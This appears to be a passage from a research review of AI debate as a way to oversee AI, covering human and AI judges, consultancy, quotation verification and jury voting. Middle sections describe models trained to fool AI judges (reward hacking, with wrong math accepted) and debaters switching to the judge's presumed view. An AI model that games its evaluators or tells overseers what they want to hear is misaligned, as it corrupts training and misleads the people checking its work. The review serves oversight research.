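The conspiracy experiments allow a rough estimate of the effect of a debate, assuming the effects of two opposing AIs add up. A person who began at 55 and heard both unrestricted AIs would gain 13.6 points and lose 12.1, ending almost where they started. If both AIs had to be accurate, the person would gain about 4.6 points and lose 11.0, a net shift towards the truth. An opponent who could reliably expose false claims might therefore have the same effect as the accuracy instruction. Without such an opponent,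 the judge would be left relying on a prior belief.

In one part of the experiment, after the unrestricted AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, another copy rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. This supports the hope that lies are easier to refute than to tell. But the setup favored the rebuttal, because the experimenters had told people that the first AI misled them, and the first AI had no chance to answer. In a real debate, the liar would accuse the honest debater of lying too.

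### Does it help to believe what you are arguing?

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues claim, an AI should argue better for an answer it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with four language models and 145 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each model every question five times, along with reworded versions, kept only the questions on which every model gave consistent answers, and counted those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

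All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when Carro and colleagues had another AI compare individual arguments, it tended to choose the ones that went against the debater's beliefs, and rated them clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence, so the extra persuasiveness didn't come from better-looking arguments.

The judge's own opinions may explain both results. Language models learn from similar material, so the judge probably shared many of the debaters' beliefs. If so, a debater arguing for its own belief was often arguing for the judge's too. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever debater defended it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. A better test would use questions on which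 two debaters disagree. If belief itself makes a debater persuasive, each should do better when arguing for the side it believes.

Even a real advantage for believed answers is not the same as an advantage for true ones. Suppose that both debaters are copies of a model whose beliefs are right on 90% of questions, and that the believed answer wins 65% of debates. The verdict is then right

0.90 × 0.65 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 62%

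of the time. Asking the model directly would do much better, provided that it answered honestly. But developers want debate for cases where they can't assume that. And when the model is sincerely wrong, its advantage in arguing for its beliefs works against the truth.

When Carro and colleagues let a model choose its side and described a judge who would probably disagree with its belief, the model often switched to the judge's presumed view. In versions of debate where each AI chooses its answer, a model may therefore try to win by agreeing with the judge and give up whatever advantage honesty offers.

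Speaking order can also decide a debate. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker can reply to everything the first has said and gets the last word. This advantage makes verdicts less accurate on average, as does a preference for whichever answer comes first.

Using simultaneous turns and showing each debate in both orders help guard against the effect of speaking order. Developers who take neither precaution would reward debaters partly for when they spoke.

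### Training against a judge

So far the debaters have mostly been models following instructions. Training debaters is a tougher test of the cancelling argument because it strengthens whatever wins. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that models trained on human approval, with no opponent to argue against them, became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right without getting better at the task.

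*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows that training a model to convince an AI judge can make its answers more persuasive but less often right. Wang trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them when a judge model rated their solutions as correct. The judge couldn't see the right answers. Accuracy on new problems didn't clearly improve in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. With one mid-sized judge, the share of solutions that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%. In the worst case, the judge accepted practically every solution, but only 2% were right.

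The errors that fooled judges were ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest of the main judges accepted the solution.

Some judges may hold out longer because they are further ahead of the model they supervise. Wang tested this explanation by comparing two combinations of judge and model chosen in advance. The judge with the larger lead should have lasted at least as long as the other, but the model fooled it 3.5 times sooner. A judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones before training began did predict how badly it was eventually fooled. However, 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations, and Wang barely tested judges weaker than the model in training, which is the case debate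 is meant for.

An opponent might have pointed out the mistake in Randy's sum. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests whether such criticism protects a judge during training. Kenton and colleagues trained a model about as strong as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against the model's answers, the judge's performance held up throughout training.

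Debate also reached a higher peak accuracy, recovering 45% of the performance gap, which is the difference between a baseline's accuracy and the best accuracy researchers think possible. If the baseline were 60% and the best possible accuracy were 80%, recovering 45% of the gap would mean reaching 69%. The benefit lasted through many further training steps and even overrode prompts designed to make the models misbehave.

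This is the best evidence so far that opposition helps when debaters train against a weak judge, but it doesn't show that persuasive tricks cancel out completely. Carro and colleagues summarise another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training with a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Rising accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the judge is safe from manipulation.

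### When a critic helps a weak judge

A critic is useful only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge takes it into account. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines both conditions, without any training. One AI wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI decided whether the solution was right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared this with a version that had no critic, in which the first AI argued for its own solution.

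The critic helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judge. With the main instructions, the judges' scores rose by 14 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The judges became 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept wrong solutions and hardly any more likely to reject right ones. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because rewarding a model for a wrong answer teaches it to repeat that answer.

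In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also became much less likely to check a solution themselves once they had its criticism, which they summarised instead of testing. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

Further rounds of argument didn't help. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, which might contain a test case that breaks the program. Kenton and colleagues did find that an extra round made up for a weaker judge, but they were training their debaters. A critic's replies might discourage a model from learning a trick even if they rarely change the verdict on an untrained model's answer.

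These results suggest that, before relying on a debate, developers could measure whether the critic beats the judge on questions with known answers, and whether the judge still does its own checking after hearing from the critic. With human judges, they could record whether people open a quoted source or run a suggested test. But the results come from only five pairings, too few to establish a general rule, and from two kinds of problem whose solutions a computer could check.

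### From AI judges to people

All the judges in these 2026 training and critic experiments were AI models, so the results may not hold for human judges. A debater can keep exploiting the same weakness in an AI judge that never changes. People may start to distrust a trick after seeing it repeatedly, or they may get tired and check less. People also differ, so a trick that works on one judge may fail on the next. A debater would then learn mainly the tricks that work on nearly everyone, and adding more judges can't correct for those.

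Wang's results suggest that people might give enough verdicts for a debater to learn how to exploit them. Against one judge, the smaller model needed about 26 training steps of 64 solutions each, or roughly 1,650 judgements, to raise the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted from about 27% to 63%. At five minutes each, human judges could supply that many verdicts in under 140 hours. The comparison is rough, since Wang's judges scored each solution precisely, which gives a model more information than a choice between two answers. But today's best models may need fewer verdicts because they have already learned a lot about how people think.

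The AI results would be more directly relevant if developers trained a model to judge most debates in place of people, as Irving and colleagues suggested.

Researchers could test how much of this carries over to people without training any debaters on human verdicts. They could save copies of the debaters at several stages of training against an AI judge, have each version debate the same questions, and ask people to judge the transcripts too. If the AI judge's accuracy fell while people's held steady, the debaters would have learned to exploit weaknesses specific to that judge. If both fell, they would have learned tricks that also work on people.

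## What happened when people judged AI debates

In several experiments, people have judged debates on questions whose answers the researchers already knew. The debates usually made the judges more accurate, but the improvement varied widely. Debates helped most when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't read, and less when the judge had to choose between two accounts and couldn't check either.

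### From a single turn to a real exchange

In the one informal debate that Irving and Askell described, a layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar. Early systematic tests were discouraging too. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one or two turns on hard reading-comprehension questions, with people writing the arguments. According to Carro and colleagues, these short debates didn't make judges more accurate. In a single turn neither side can answer the other, so the judge doesn't find out which claims the other side could rebut.

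In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the debaters reply to each other. This is the New York University study that Bowman described in his talk. Nineteen people took turns debating and judging, including twelve undergraduates from the university's debating team and six members of the research team. The questions were about science-fiction stories. Most readers who had only 45 seconds with the story had got them wrong, while every reader with unlimited time had got them right. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one.

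Only the debaters could read the story. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that debaters couldn't pass off invented ones as real. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round.

Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies with human consultants. Judges rarely had a view about the answer beforehand (in 91% of debates, their initial confidence in either answer was between 45% and 55%), so nearly all of their accuracy came from what they read. Because some questions were ambiguous, the researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%.

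The ten-point advantage over consultancy is uncertain. With this many sessions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 21 points. The researchers also added the consultancies four months after the debates started, and the mix of participants changed in between. By then, both the judges and the people lying to them had more practice.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated itself, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for people. In consultancies, judges were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because its lies were clumsy and easy to spot. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the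 judge 40% of the time.

The GPT-4 debates look even worse under the system used to score judges, which heavily penalized confident mistakes. Judges were right 78% of the time, but their average score was lower than if they had ended each debate immediately with their confidence at 50–50.

### Why the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues examined every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict and noted what had gone wrong. The percentages they report fit 24 debates, many of which had more than one problem. Among the problems were these:

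- the honest debater left out important evidence (11 debates)
- the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater (9)
- the liar played to a mistaken intuition of the judge's (7)
- the judge stopped after one round (6)
- the judge misread the question (4)
- rhetoric or style persuaded the judge (2)

The most common problem was with the debater, so a more skilful honest debater might have won some of these debates, but a more skilful liar might also have won some that the honest side won. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that there may be strong dishonest strategies that their debaters never found.

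Some of the judges' mistakes would be easy to prevent. A judge could restate the question before the debate begins, and the rules could require a second round.

Only two of the 24 mistakes were attributed to rhetoric, which is encouraging, but the true number may be higher because people seldom notice when rhetoric influences them. At least one debater arguing for the right answer also lied on purpose, thinking it would help them win.

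### Better AI debaters and selected judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection but stronger AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument and another model chose the one most likely to persuade. Debates lasted three rounds, and each side could use at most 150 words per round. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones.

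People who saw just the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Accuracy was 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Debate judges were equally accurate whether they could ask questions along the way or only read a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because a judge who asks questions can steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

Thirty paid annotators went through training, and the researchers kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. They avoided selecting people for accuracy because that would have required the right answers, which nobody has in real use. But if most judges are right most of the time, those who agree with the majority will tend to be more accurate, so a random group of people might score below 88%.

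The paper's title refers to a result that Khan and colleagues obtained with AI judges, not people. They entered 20 AI debaters of varying strength in a tournament, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and gave each an Elo rating like those of chess players. Each debater had one rating for the debates in which it defended the right answer and another for those in which it defended the wrong one. If the first rating is higher by *A* points, and the debater argues against a copy of itself, the right answer should win with probability

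1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*A*/400)).

An advantage of 200 points gives 76%, and 300 points gives 85%. The more persuasive debaters had larger advantages, so the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. But the judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

This gives limited support to the hope that better debaters help judges find the truth. Choosing the best of 16 drafts puts much less pressure on a judge than training on thousands of verdicts would. The models had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty, which may have made them better at arguing for right answers. The evidence on human judges is only a comparison between studies. Judges were right in 78% of debates between copies of plain GPT-4 and 88% of debates between the stronger debaters, but the studies also used different judges.

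### People who can't program judge code

All of these judges had the skill they needed but lacked a text. A person supervising a very capable AI will often lack both. In 2024 researchers at New York University tried a harder test, in which people with no programming experience judged debates about code. The judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. The judge could also use a search engine.

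The researchers ran two pilots with five judges, all of whom had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiment. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies. The judges caught lying consultants so easily that an opponent could add little, and the researchers dropped the project in that form.

The AI models were bad at defending wrong answers to easy questions. One question was about a program that counts the sentences beginning with the word "I". For the input "Hello world", the right answer is 0, but a consultant defending 1 argued that the text met the condition in an abstract sense. On harder questions, even the models defending right answers made mistakes, and one consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5. Claude 3 Opus also refused to take part when its instructions hinted at misleading anybody, so the researchers had to remove the hints.

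The gap in expertise was also smaller than intended. One judge worked through an easy program step by step and got the answer. The judges hardly used the search engine, visiting less than one website per session on average.

The trial provides little evidence about whether debate works, because it never created the situation debate is meant for. That situation may be easier to create now. Hackenburg and colleagues found that later models out-argued champion human debaters, so these models could probably make a better argument than "in an abstract sense".

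### When judges already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which people have firm views. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources, debated each claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them.

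Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate helped both groups of judges about equally, raising accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% in the mainstream group and from 62.0% to 69.0% among the sceptics.

The improvements reported in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences between judges' final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, not the gains from debate itself. The difference is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy with a single AI lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0%, while it raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%.

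Rahman and colleagues also found that when a judge's first answer was right and the consultant contradicted it, mainstream judges gave up the right answer in about 60% of sessions and sceptics in about 39%. When the judge had been wrong and the consultant was right, sceptics accepted the correction 72% of the time, nearly as often as mainstream judges (78%), so they weren't simply ignoring the AI.

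Across all sessions, judges reached the right answer about 84% of the time when their consultant defended it, but only about 37% of the time when their consultant defended the wrong one. So the verdict depended largely on which side the AI defended. In a debate, one side always defends the right answer. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

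A sensible general belief doesn't settle a specific claim, which may explain why the mainstream judges started only two points ahead of the sceptics. Someone who believes that masks work may still be unsure whether home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

The study's main weakness is that the judges already knew something about the subject, while people supervising an AI on an unfamiliar problem might not. The average judge also took part in about nine debates, so the 448 debates provide less evidence than they would if each had a different judge.

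### When the AI is usually right

A consultant who defends the wrong answer half of the time is convenient for comparison but unrealistic. Real AI systems are right more than half of the time, and people know it. Recchia and colleagues therefore told their participants that the AI was right most of the time, but not always. One of their two studies tested something close to a debate, though neither tested a full one.

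In that study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI's own answer was right for three of the four. Everyone could chat with the AI before deciding, and half the participants first saw its arguments for both answers, somewhat like a debate in which each side speaks once.

People were right 55% of the time on their own, 69% after chatting with the AI, and 73% if they had also seen both arguments. The difference between 69% and 73% was too small to be statistically reliable. People would have scored 75% by accepting whatever the AI answered when asked directly.

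The arguments made people less deferential. On average, those who saw both sides moved 1.07 log-odds units towards the AI's answer, compared with 1.60 for the others. (The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).) A judge who started at 50–50 would end 74% sure that the AI is right instead of 83%. This caution helped on the questions where the AI was wrong, which people who had seen both arguments answered more accurately. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Even so, people got the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where the AI was wrong, and in 20 of those the AI had changed its answer during the chat.

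Their other study gave people much more time and a way to check the AI's answers. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw the AI's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received research suggestions written by the AI, but these made no overall difference. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without.

Doing the research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the AI's reasoning, even if the mistake was in another part. Ten people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answer also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen it.

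A judge in a debate could have the same problem if they know, or can guess, which answer the AI would give on its own. Confirming one of the AI's quotations might make them trust its whole case more.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with an AI answered difficult questions better than either the people or the AI did alone. That result had seemed encouraging for human supervision, but the reanalysis found that on the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues think many participants simply answered if they knew and otherwise accepted what the AI said.

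Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the AI is right on 75% of all questions, including 75% of those the person doesn't know. The strategy gives

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80%,

which beats the AI without the person ever judging one of its arguments. If the AI improves to 98%, the same strategy gives 98.4%, and the person adds almost nothing. The reanalysis can't prove that people did this, since hard questions may simply lead to longer conversations. The pattern was also absent from the reading-comprehension questions.

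Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple procedures they tested, and none of the evidence here shows that debate fails. It does show that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges using any procedure of this kind did better than they would with a modern AI that simply argued for the answer it preferred. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, more than people achieved with a debate, so asking it would have been the better method, provided that it answered honestly.

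### Unfamiliar science with nothing to check

Carro and colleagues' experiment comes closest to showing how untrained people judge an AI debate when they can't check anything. Each person judged only one debate and was told not to look anything up.

The debate about supersonic aircraft shows how hard judging can be. To keep the two sides distinct, the researchers told each debater to stay consistent with a general position, so the liar had to maintain that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that the US had banned supersonic flights over its territory in 1973. The liar replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who remembered Concorde could settle the matter at once, but any other judge had to choose between two confident AI systems that contradicted each other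 about a historical fact.

Of the 92 judges, 38 were right before the debate (41.3%) and 53 afterwards (57.6%). In a separate group of 80 who talked to a consultant, 41 were right before and 39 afterwards. The usual approximation for the 95% confidence interval of the final accuracy is

0.576 ± 1.96 × √(0.576 × 0.424 ÷ 92) = 0.576 ± 0.101,

or about 47% to 68%. So these judges clearly improved, but their final accuracy isn't clearly above guessing.

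A group that starts below 50% accuracy will improve a little if some of its members change their answers at random. Here, 23 judges, a quarter of the total, changed their answers. If they had done so at random, about 9 or 10 would have gone from right to wrong and 13 or 14 from wrong to right, for a net gain of about 4 correct answers. Only 4 actually went from right to wrong, while 19 went from wrong to right, a net gain of 15. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the debate.

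Carro and colleagues had other people read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. Before any discussion, about 190 of all 324 people (59%) gave the right verdict, with a confidence interval of about 53% to 64%. That is better than guessing, but the gain in this larger sample is about 10 points, not 16.

Among judges who began with the right general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft exist, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Those who began with the wrong one, about half of the 92 judges, improved more, from 20% to 44%, but most of them still gave the wrong verdict. These figures imply a final accuracy of about 65% if 80% of judges had started with the right general belief, and about 50% if only 20% had.

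Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. After the debate about US policy, for instance, the question might be about an aircraft accident in 2000. They got 58% right. Carro and colleagues think the benefit carries over to related questions, but this result could easily be chance.

Apart from the small sample, the main weakness is that the researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. The results are also hard to generalise because the liar had to defend a false general position, and a liar free to choose a subtler story might have done better.

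### The opponent adds about ten points

Side by side, the experiments look quite consistent in one respect and very different in another:

| Experiment | Judges | What the debaters had | Judge alone | Both sides argued | One AI or person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 people who also debated | Whole story, verified quotations | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | The same pool | Whole story, verified quotations | About 50% | 78% | 80% |
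| Khan and colleagues | 21 selected and trained annotators | Whole story, verified quotations | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people with known views on COVID-19 | Reference sources to cite | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Recchia and colleagues, chat study | 192 people recruited online | General knowledge | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 people recruited online | General knowledge | 41% | 58% | 49% |

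(Michael and colleagues didn't measure accuracy without help, so 50% is an estimate from the judges' opening beliefs. The consultancy groups in the COVID-19 and technical experiments started at 61% and 51%. Recchia and colleagues' single AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the other consultants on about half.)

Leaving aside plain GPT-4 and the chat study, debate beat consultancy by 9 or 10 percentage points in every experiment. Consultancy itself helped in some experiments but not in others. Consultants with a story hidden from the judge raised accuracy from about 50% to 74% in one experiment and from 60% to 78% in the other, despite defending the wrong answer half the time. Consultants without such a story did not improve accuracy on COVID-19 or technical subjects.

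So the large gains in the story experiments mostly came from something judges could get even from a single adviser who might be lying, probably the quotations. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps more when it gives judges information they lack than when it has to change a belief they already hold. Judges in the story experiments hadn't read the stories, so they had no mistaken beliefs about them to change.

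The similar ten-point differences are only limited evidence that the opponent helped equally in both experiments. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 24 points. The experiments also look less alike in d′, where the difference between debate and consultancy is about 0.57 for Khan and colleagues and 0.31 for Carro and colleagues. The opponent may therefore have helped more where there was something to quote.

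Practice could also explain the overall pattern. The people who judged story debates had weeks of training or repeated feedback, while Carro and colleagues' judges saw one debate each. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving novices debates with verified quotations and practised judges debates without them.

### How much do the quotations do?

A tool that verifies quotations does part of the judge's work. Suppose the question is why a captain turned back, and the honest debater quotes a line saying that the fuel was low. The liar can't deny that the line exists or make up another saying that the engines failed, so the liar has to explain the real quotation away. Without the tool, the liar could invent a whole story that supports the wrong answer, and the judge couldn't detect it. Khan and colleagues say this, and limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence.

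In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges most often went wrong because the honest debater argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. In consultancies, judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the key quotations out of the dishonest consultant.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean. Suppose judges are right 95% of the time when the honest debater produces a decisive passage, and otherwise guess. An overall accuracy of 84% then requires a decisive passage in 76% of debates, since

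0.76 × 0.95 + 0.24 × 0.50 = 84%.

On these assumptions, a judge who has been right 84% of the time would be right 50% of the time on questions where no passage settles the answer. The numbers are invented, but we couldn't rule them out from the judge's record alone.

However, the amount of text quoted doesn't fully explain how accurate judges were. Human consultants showed judges 5.8% of the story and human debaters showed them 3.5%, yet the consultants' judges were less accurate. A liar can mislead with genuine quotations by leaving out the ones that matter, but in a debate the opponent can supply them.

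The judge also makes a difference. Khan and colleagues had AI models judge the same kind of debate, with the same verified quotations, and the best of them reached 76% where people reached 88%. Somebody still has to see which quotation answers the question. In Michael and colleagues' study, half of the judges were right in at least 90% of their human debates, so some people may be much better at this than others. (The top two made no mistakes in 36 debates between them, which is less impressive than it sounds. If they judged 18 each, a person who is right 84% of the time would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record, so one such record among 19 judges would be unsurprising.)

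A direct test would be to show two groups of people the same debates, in which the liar can invent quotations, and mark the genuine quotations for only one group. The difference in accuracy would show how much of the judges' success depends on the marks. If the group without marks did almost as well, people would be better at spotting invented quotations than the other experiments suggest.

Khan and colleagues expect practical versions of debate to rely on something similar, such as trusted sources, experimental data or mathematical software. That would help, but a verified quotation from a story is as good as a fact, because whatever is written about fictional characters is true of them. A scientific paper can be wrong, so if a liar quotes one accurately, the tool confirms only that the words are there. The judge still has to decide whether the study was any good, which jurors often fail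 to do even with an opposing expert to help them.

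## Do more judges, stated confidence or scoring by parts help?

A single verdict on a debate may be only a little better than a guess. To improve on it, developers can ask several judges, ignore verdicts given with little confidence, or have people score separate points before reaching a conclusion. All of these can reduce random errors, but they do much less to reduce errors that most judges share, which are the ones trained debaters have most reason to exploit.

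### When a majority beats its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what people now call the jury theorem. Suppose each member of a jury is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. A majority vote then becomes more reliable as the jury grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. With three judges, the majority is right with probability

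*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is 65% when *p* is 60%. Seven such judges get 71%, and 101 get about 98%.

Keeping judges apart doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never meet can still be misled by the same evidence, concepts, or even the same noisy room. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 20% of the time on the rest, where something misleads most people. Their average accuracy is 60%. The majority of a very large jury gets the first group right and the second group wrong, so the jury's accuracy levels off at 80%.

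| Number of judges | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 7 | 71% | 71% |
| 25 | 85% | 79% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

The two columns are the same to the nearest percentage point for panels of up to seven judges. An experiment with small panels could therefore match Condorcet's prediction without showing that a jury of 100 would be nearly infallible.

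Unanimous verdicts would help show whether judges' errors are independent or partly shared. If errors are independent, seven judges all agree on about 3% of questions, and they are right on 94% of those. If errors are partly shared, they all agree on 11% of questions but are right on only 61% of those, because many of the unanimous verdicts come from the misleading fifth of questions. Three unanimous judges would be right 69% of the time with partly shared errors, so agreement among more people is worse evidence in this case. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn of this sort of mistake in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*: people assessing AI safety may become overconfident by treating related pieces of evidence as independent.

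Adding judges can lower accuracy. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. One judge averages 67.5% and a majority vote of three averages 70%, but a very large jury averages only about 50%, because its majority is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also warns that majority votes can make weakly bad judgements worse.

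Condorcet's two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. Votes can be treated as independent only across cases in which all the influences the judges share are the same, such as debates containing the same misleading statistic. In some of those cases most judges will be wrong, so the assumption that each is usually right fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that larger groups may well be more reliable, but that the idea of an infallible crowd is untenable.

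Trained debaters make this worse by changing the mix of questions. If they learn to bring up misleading questions in three-fifths of debates instead of one-fifth, a single judge and a very large jury are both right 40% of the time. In terms of Irving's error model, extra judges reduce the share of questions people get wrong only where the errors are random.

### Many readers of one transcript

The judges of a debate usually all read the same transcript, so they share more evidence than most voters do. Dietrich and List (2004) analyse this situation for courts in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and jurors can't think of any explanation except that the person was there. Consulting more jurors about the hair won't help. Similarly, if you know that a defendant is guilty but ten jurors have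 voted to acquit, the evidence is probably misleading, so you should expect the eleventh to acquit too.

In their model, jurors' votes are independent once the evidence is fixed, and each juror is more likely than not to read it as an ideal observer would. A larger jury is then more likely to reach the ideal observer's reading, but its accuracy can't exceed the probability that the evidence points to the truth.

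For debate, this suggests having judges read different transcripts of the same question. Suppose that 80% of transcripts favour the right answer and that each judge reads a transcript correctly 80% of the time. One judge is right in 68% of debates (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, where the second term covers judges who misread a misleading transcript). If nine judges read the same transcript, the majority is right 79% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 80%. If the AIs debate the question nine times from scratch, with a different judge for each debate, the majority is right 87% of the time.

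The second arrangement needs no more human work, only more computing, but it doesn't help if every debate goes wrong in the same way.

### What happened when judges voted

Carro and colleagues provide the main evidence on voting in AI debates. They formed 72 groups of three from existing participants instead of recruiting juries, and the members of each group had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

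These gains of almost 20 points combine the effects of debate and voting. Single judges in a similar pool of participants were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. Compared with that figure, voting itself added about one point with a simple majority and about four with a weighted one. The weighted vote was right for 47 groups and the simple vote for 45, and the 95% confidence interval for each vote's accuracy extends more than 10 points in each direction.

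Carro and colleagues also sorted the groups by what most members believed at the start about a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Groups in which most members began with the true belief gave the right verdict 83% of the time, and the other groups 42%. In the experiments these participants came from, individual judges were right after the debate about 70% of the time if they began with the true belief and about 44% if they began with the false one. From those figures, Condorcet's formula predicts 78% and 41% for groups of three. The comparison is rough because many groups were mixed, but voting seems to have helped the judges who were mostly right but not those who were mostly wrong.

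AI judges can share errors too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports 20 sets of results. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting wrong solutions. In one set of 120 debates, every error did. Developers could require several judges to accept a solution unanimously. If three judges each accept 20% of wrong solutions and err independently, all three will accept the same wrong solution less than 1% of the time. But if the same solutions fool all three, the panel will still accept 20% of wrong solutions.

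### Why discussion helped in one experiment and not another

Judges in a study by Carro and colleagues were no more accurate after talking to each other, even though small groups are good at solving logic puzzles together. The 127 participants read a debate, gave a verdict, and then discussed it online in groups of two to four for 3 to 10 minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part but stayed neutral. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

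Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models, one assigned to each answer. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and their confidence again rose by five points.

Discussion among AI judges lowered accuracy in some panels and raised it in others. In one experiment, researchers formed panels from three copies of one model and instructed each copy to begin with a true or false general belief. Forcing these panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Without that requirement, judges who were the only ones on their panel with the true belief gave up a right answer more often than judges who were the only ones with the false belief adopted one (26% compared with 18%). Panels of seven judges, drawn from five models and given different personal backgrounds, improved from 58% to 64% after discussion. The design can't separate the effect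 of using different models from that of the backgrounds.

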